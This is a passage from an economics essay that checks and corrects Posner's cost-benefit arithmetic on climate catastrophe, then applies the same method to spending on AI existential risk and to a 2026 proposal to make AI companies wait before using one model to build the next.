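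But suppose that by 2014 everyone will know whether the loss will occur, and that controls imposed then will work just as well. At 3 per cent, $500 billion in ten years has a present value of $372 billion. (Posner gives $425 billion, which would fit a rate of about 1.6 per cent.) There is a 30 per cent chance of not needing the controls, so the expected cost of waiting is 70 per cent of $372 billion, or $260 billion. Waiting therefore saves $240 billion, of which $128 billion comes from paying later. The other $112 billion is option value, the value of being able to decide once more is known.

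Posner then adds a third policy of modest controls now, costing $100 billion. These controls do not affect emissions but speed up technological progress, which halves the cost of full controls in 2014 to $250 billion. The expected present value of that later cost is $130 billion. Posner gives $170 billion, which is a second error, since even his own discount factor yields $149 billion.

| Policy | Expected cost, Posner | Expected cost, corrected |
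|---|---|---|
| Full controls now | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Wait until 2014 | $297.5 billion | $260 billion |
| Spend $100 billion now, decide in 2014 | $270 billion | $230 billion |

Posner's conclusion still holds. Spending $100 billion early saves $130 billion, close to his figure of $127.5 billion because the two errors nearly cancel out. But the margin is thin, and the early spending would not pay for itself if the chance of the bad outcome were below about 54 per cent. At a discount rate of 7 per cent it saves only $89 billion, so an American agency following the 2026 guidance would reach opposite conclusions at its two discount rates.

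The example assumes that nothing bad can happen before 2024. Posner says that a "not wholly negligible" chance of the $1 trillion loss arriving in 2014, when it would be too late to avert, would be a reason to impose strict controls at once. On his numbers, full controls cost $270 billion more than the cheapest policy, so the separate risk of an early $1 trillion loss would have to exceed 27 per cent to justify them. With the book's $67 trillion loss, a chance of about 1 in 250 would be enough. The argument for insurance therefore depends on abrupt warming being far more destructive than the example assumes, or on society being strongly averse to risk.

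### A tax to force new technology

Posner's modest early controls would be a tax on carbon dioxide emissions. Economists usually expect such a tax to work by making people burn less fuel. Posner asks what would happen if people could not cut back at all in the short run. Emissions would stay the same at first, but fuel would become very expensive, and companies would have a strong incentive to develop alternatives. He thinks the tax could do more in the long run under these conditions than if people could partly escape it by driving less. A 20 per cent cut in emissions would still leave the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rising, whereas a technological breakthrough might bring emissions to zero.

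Posner wants to tax net emissions, so that a power company could lower its tax bill by capturing carbon dioxide or removing it from the air. A petrol tax would not give companies that incentive. The emissions tax would also raise revenue that could replace less efficient taxes, so its cost to society would be much smaller than what companies pay. It could work even if some countries did not take part. If North America, Europe and Japan taxed emissions from cars, the world's car makers would have enough reason to develop cleaner ones, whatever China did.

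Posner prefers a tax on emissions to research subsidies because the affected industries, rather than officials, would choose which technologies to back. The tax also limits waste, because if a certain amount of carbon dioxide does $1 of harm and is taxed at $1, no company will spend $1.01 to avoid emitting it. He makes an exception for basic research, because inventors can profit from most other research through patents and trade secrets. This reasoning is optimistic, because competitors often learn from an invention without paying for it.

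Parson called the proposal "approximately right", though neither new nor adequately supported. Posner does not say how high the tax should be or how it should change over time. Parson would phase it in gradually, with a firm commitment to later increases, so that companies need not scrap equipment early. He also faulted Posner for ignoring the large literature on what emission cuts cost. Estimates of the cost of holding carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level ranged from a few tenths of a per cent to a few per cent of future output, and the right tax depends on where in that range the true cost falls.

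He also objected to how the book dismisses gradual warming. Posner starts from an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that 2.4°C of warming by 2105 would cost $4 trillion in present value. He takes this as the cost of gradual change and judges it too small to matter. But about half of it was what people would pay to avoid a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the figure does not isolate the cost of gradual warming in the way his argument requires.

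Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis of abrupt warming also contains an arithmetical error. The book gives an implied probability of 1 in 388,000 a year, but the correct result is 1 in 39,000. When Parson added government spending on energy technology, which Posner had left out, and moved the disaster a few decades into the future, the implied probability rose to about 1 in 10,000 a year. Parson's own estimate of the real risk was between 1 in 1,000 and several per cent over the century, or very roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year. Spending may therefore have been about right, which largely removes Posner's strongest numerical evidence that climate risk is neglected.

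The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected to using cost-benefit analysis here at all. In the summary of her review in the Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), she notes that Posner admits the probabilities are unknowable and the benefits incalculable. She saw two books in one, a very fine one about catastrophic risks and the limits of fashionable methods, and a disappointing one in which Posner clings to those methods. Her criticism fits the climate chapter well, since no calculation in it produces the tax. The option example is less vulnerable to it because, although it also needs a probability, it shows how high that probability has to be. People who disagree about the climate can still use that threshold.

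### When the expected loss has no limit

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman challenged this assumption in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), with a result he called the "dismal theorem". As consumption falls, each remaining dollar becomes more valuable. With μ at 1.25, a dollar is worth about 316 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of today's level. Weitzman argued that there is too little evidence to say how unlikely the worst outcomes are. This leaves a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of these outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. If the probability falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, the expected value of protecting future consumption is infinite, and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

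Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these conditions imply that society should give up almost everything to remove even a minute chance of extinction, and nobody behaves that way. Nordhaus also tried pessimistic settings in his own climate model and found that the economy collapsed only if governments failed to respond as the damage mounted. This is less comforting if warming is abrupt, because governments may have no time to respond.

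Weitzman knew that a limit on the worst possible loss would make the answer finite, but he warned that the answer might then depend heavily on the limit. Posner's $600 trillion valuation of extinction is such a limit. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance of losing $2 trillion, a 1 in 4 chance of losing $4 trillion, and so on, with the probability halving each time the loss doubles. Each step adds $1 trillion to the expected loss, so without a limit the total grows forever. If losses stop at $600 trillion, the expected loss is about $10 trillion, and a limit 100 times higher raises it only to about $17 trillion. With a fatter tail, in which each doubling of the loss makes it only a third less likely, the same increase in the limit raises the expected loss from about $40 trillion to $285 trillion. How much the price put on extinction matters therefore depends on the shape of the tail, the part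 of the distribution with the least evidence.

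## Artificial intelligence, which the chapter leaves out

Posner's chapter never mentions artificial intelligence, although the volume it appeared in includes a chapter on the subject by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Posner's book does discuss machines that might attack or enslave people, but Parson reports that it soon drops them, on the grounds that decades of scientific advance would have to come first. In *Catastrophe*, a review on an investor's blog, Peter (2005) regretted that Posner passed over AI and guessed that he did so because law and economics can do little about what is mostly an engineering problem.

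Economists have since written a good deal about AI, and several cite Posner's book as a forerunner. In one respect AI suits his method better than global warming does, because the danger may be close. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss ten years away keeps 74 per cent of its value, and even at 7 per cent it keeps about half. The hard questions are how likely the disaster is and how much any precaution would reduce the risk.

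### What safety is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of the people exposed to it. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing even a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

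Jones then asks what share of income, s, people should spend on reducing the risk. He applies the same next-dollar test as Posner, which gives

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis leaves out effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones assumes that this elasticity is at least 0.01 and that the risk is 1 per cent, and measures the value of life in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption, so at an elasticity of 0.01 the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

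His full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent. In a third of them the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These figures leave out future generations. Giving them a modest weight raises spending in the baseline to 29.5 per cent.

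The larger percentages fail a simple check. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It cuts the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The units seem to be mismatched, because a life is valued in the model at 180 years of consumption, but ten years of spending is counted as though the whole decade's consumption were worth one year's. When both are measured in years of consumption, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The same correction would bring most of the simulations to zero as well.

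The short formula needs a smaller correction. In the earlier notation for Posner's method, the right amount to spend is E = aPL, which here is 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 a person. That is indeed 1.8 per cent of a year's consumption, but it is the budget for the whole decade. Spread over ten years, it comes to about $33 billion a year for 330 million Americans.

So the same author's inputs support spending either nothing or $33 billion a year, depending on how productive the first few billion dollars are assumed to be. With a constant elasticity, early spending is extremely productive. In the full model, it is barely more productive than later spending, so $30 billion (a thousandth of GDP) removes less than a thousandth of the removable risk. The first assumption seems closer to how research usually goes, since people tend to try the most promising ideas first, but nobody has measured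 whether it holds for AI safety.

### Posner's division

The inverse method needs a figure for current spending, and good ones are scarce. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, could cite only an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. Suppose the United States now spends $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over a decade. The loss of 330 million lives at $10 million each is $3.3 quadrillion, so the spending implies a risk of about 1 in 330,000 over the decade. If the elasticity is only 0.01, the same spending would be right for a risk of 1 in 3,300. (Jones's formula as printed gives 1 in 54,000, mostly because of the mismatch of units.)

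The researchers' median of 5 per cent is 165 times higher than 1 in 3,300. Even if they exaggerate the risk fivefold, $1 billion is far too little unless the elasticity is well below 0.01. As with asteroids, additional spending is easier to judge than total spending. An extra $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by at least 1 in 3.3 million.

Telescopes can find asteroids without restricting anyone, but much of what might make AI safer consists of rules about how companies build it. The cost of such rules is mainly lost or delayed benefits, which figures for safety spending don't include. Parson made the same complaint about bioterrorism.

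### Counting only people alive today

Posner's dollar value for human extinction included an allowance for future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments spend too little even if future generations are left out of the calculation. They see leaving them out as a political advantage. If the loss of all future people counts as overwhelmingly bad, it justifies almost any sacrifice by the present generation, which voters would not accept.

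They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply at least a 17 per cent risk of catastrophe over the century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people would kill five in nine Americans, so each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

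They weigh this against a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they assume it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted over ten years at 7 per cent. With their preferred figures (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

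The weak point is the figure of 0.1 points, which they defend as a low bar but don't derive. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so the total is little guide to AI spending. Their method can be applied to the AI part separately. On their cautious figures, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is much easier to believe than the one claimed for the whole package.

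### Whether to build it at all

The calculations so far assume that powerful AI will arrive. Growiec and Prettner also ask when humanity would do better not to build it, which is closer to Posner's question about the collider. They suppose that AI able to do all human work would raise economic growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, but might kill everyone at once. With a 3 per cent discount rate, they find that building it is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent.

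This threshold depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which is μ in the Ramsey rule. The 0.28 per cent figure assumes that μ is 1.5. If μ is 1, the acceptable risk is 45 per cent, and if μ is 2, it is about 1 in 87,000. When μ is above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit, so no amount of growth makes up for a substantial chance of death. The British Treasury's reviewers chose 1.25, which lies between 1, where a 5 per cent risk would be acceptable, and 1.5, where it would not.

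Growiec and Prettner also calculate what society would pay to remove the risk. Even with μ at 1, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing that fast would be only about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been. To avoid a 1 per cent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent risk fifty years later, people would give up at least 10 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But these figures are the most that people would pay to eliminate the risk entirely. Like Posner's totals, they show that eliminating it would be very valuable, but the calculation does not include how much spending would reduce the risk.

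The answer also changes if AI makes people live longer. Jones cites his own 2024 finding that relatively large risks can then be worth taking. In a simplified case, someone with 40 years left who cares only about the number of years they live would accept a gamble between immediate death and 80 more years, as long as the chance of death was no more than 50 per cent. The possible gain and loss are both in years of life, so the falling value of extra consumption no longer matters.

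Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the volume containing Posner's chapter, made a similar argument in 2026. Considering only the interests of people already alive, he compared developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concluded that high risks can be worth accepting, and that it may be best to move quickly towards the technology and then pause briefly before deploying it in full. The argument is strong for people who are old or ill, but much weaker for anyone who also cares whether there are future generations, since those generations would bear the loss without having had the chance of a cure.

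### Several catastrophes at once

Posner evaluates each catastrophe separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that this can lead to the wrong policy. If a society faces five catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth more than it costs on its own, the best policy may still be to prevent only some of them. Each large project makes people poorer, so they can less easily spare the money for the next one.

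Their model can be turned into a small example. Suppose people would give up 20 per cent of consumption for ever to remove any one of five equal dangers, and that removing each costs 15 per cent. Let μ be 2. For n dangers removed, welfare improves whenever this score rises above 1:

(1 + 0.25n) × 0.85ⁿ

The first bracket grows by the same amount with each danger removed, while the costs compound. Removing two dangers gives the best score, 1.08, compared with 1.06 for removing one. Removing all five gives a score just under 1, slightly worse than doing nothing, even though each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

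The problem disappears when projects are small. Spending $33 billion a year on AI safety would take about a tenth of 1 per cent of American output, and a government could do that as well as look for asteroids and stockpile vaccines. Posner's proposals, which call for a few billion dollars each, also avoid the problem. But Growiec and Prettner's 87.5 per cent for AI can't be combined with similar shares for nuclear war and pandemics, because the total would exceed 100 per cent.

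### Benefits against precaution

The legal scholar John McGinnis used cost-benefit reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion about regulation. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote him as finding "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risk. He argued that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, that experts disagree about whether the existential danger is real, and that regulators should therefore wait until they know more.

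Part of this is an argument from option value. As in Posner's climate example, waiting does little harm only if acting later works as well as acting now, which may not be true if AI systems improve faster than governments can respond. The other part compares a sure benefit with a doubtful harm. But a lack of consensus about the harm doesn't make its probability zero, and the comparison needs an estimate of how much of the benefit a particular rule would destroy, which is far less for a requirement to test models than for a ban.

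Druzin and colleagues would rather avoid the comparison and rely on the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the principle forbids governments to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They stress that cost-effectiveness means finding the cheapest way to reach a goal, and doesn't require showing that the goal is worth the cost. On this view, states already have a duty to regulate AI. Druzin and colleagues also favour making developers prove that their products are safe, though they concede that this version of the principle lacks enough international support.

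They draw on Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who is generally critical of the precautionary principle but accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But his general criticism still applies. A strong version of the principle can forbid both action and inaction, and AI might help prevent a pandemic as well as cause one. The principle also doesn't indicate how much precaution to take, since a $1 billion research programme and a worldwide ban both count as precautions. Posner's arithmetic at least shows what someone has to believe to prefer one to the other.

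### A proposal to slow down

That arithmetic can be applied to a specific plan put forward at the end of November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for American legislation on the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself. He opposes stopping development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

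David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to this kind of rule before the November plan. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, instead of a government approval system. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him saying that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". In December, according to Axios, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

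The cost of a delay depends on how much AI would otherwise have added to the economy. Suppose it would add one percentage point a year to American growth. In a $30 trillion economy, postponing that by 90 days would reduce output by about $75 billion a year, or $640 billion over ten years at a 3 per cent discount rate. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the probability of one by at least about 1 in 5,000.

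A delay has to reduce the risk by more if AI brings cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a 90-day delay would mean about 370,000 more deaths, and to justify them it would have to lower the risk of killing everyone by about 1 in 900. Counting years of life instead of lives would make the loss smaller, because most of those who die are old. Both figures are probably too high, since the rule would delay only the use of a model to build its successor, and doctors and scientists could keep using the models they had.

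What testers can learn during the delay matters just as much, because waiting lowers the risk only if they find a danger they would otherwise have missed and somebody acts on it. The table shows how likely that has to be for a 90-day wait to break even.

| Risk of catastrophe from the next model | If the wait delays only growth | If the wait delays cures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19% | Never breaks even |

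If the tests are of some use, the wait seems worthwhile for a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. At 1 in 1,000 this is doubtful, and for a still safer model the wait is not worthwhile. This favours basing the length of the wait on what the first tests find, rather than setting the same number of days for every model. However, a fixed rule is easier to enforce and leaves less to the judgement of people with a stake in the answer.

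Sacks's alternative, liability, comes from Posner's own field. It gives companies a reason to take worthwhile precautions, as under the Hand rule, and it works well for ordinary accidents. But no company could pay for a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, and no court would exist after an extinction to order payment. A firm that can lose at most its own value will take too little care to prevent losses larger than that. This is the standard economic argument for adding regulation to liability when the possible harm is very large.

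His complaint about capture is harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was pushing companies towards the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A delay that applies equally to every company tends to keep the leader ahead. Posner had a similar worry about the physicists who vouched for the safety of their own collider. Growiec and Prettner add that the heads of AI companies may be unusually willing to take risks, so their private choices are a poor guide to what the public would accept.

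This is a reason for Congress to set the length of the wait, and for evaluators to answer to someone other than the company they are inspecting, but it is not a reason to reject a wait altogether. Unlike Posner's carbon tax, a wait imposed only on American laboratories gives foreign ones no reason to change what they do, and a dangerous model built elsewhere would threaten Americans just as much. If rivals use the 90 days to catch up, the delay may lower the risk from one company's model while raising it from another's.
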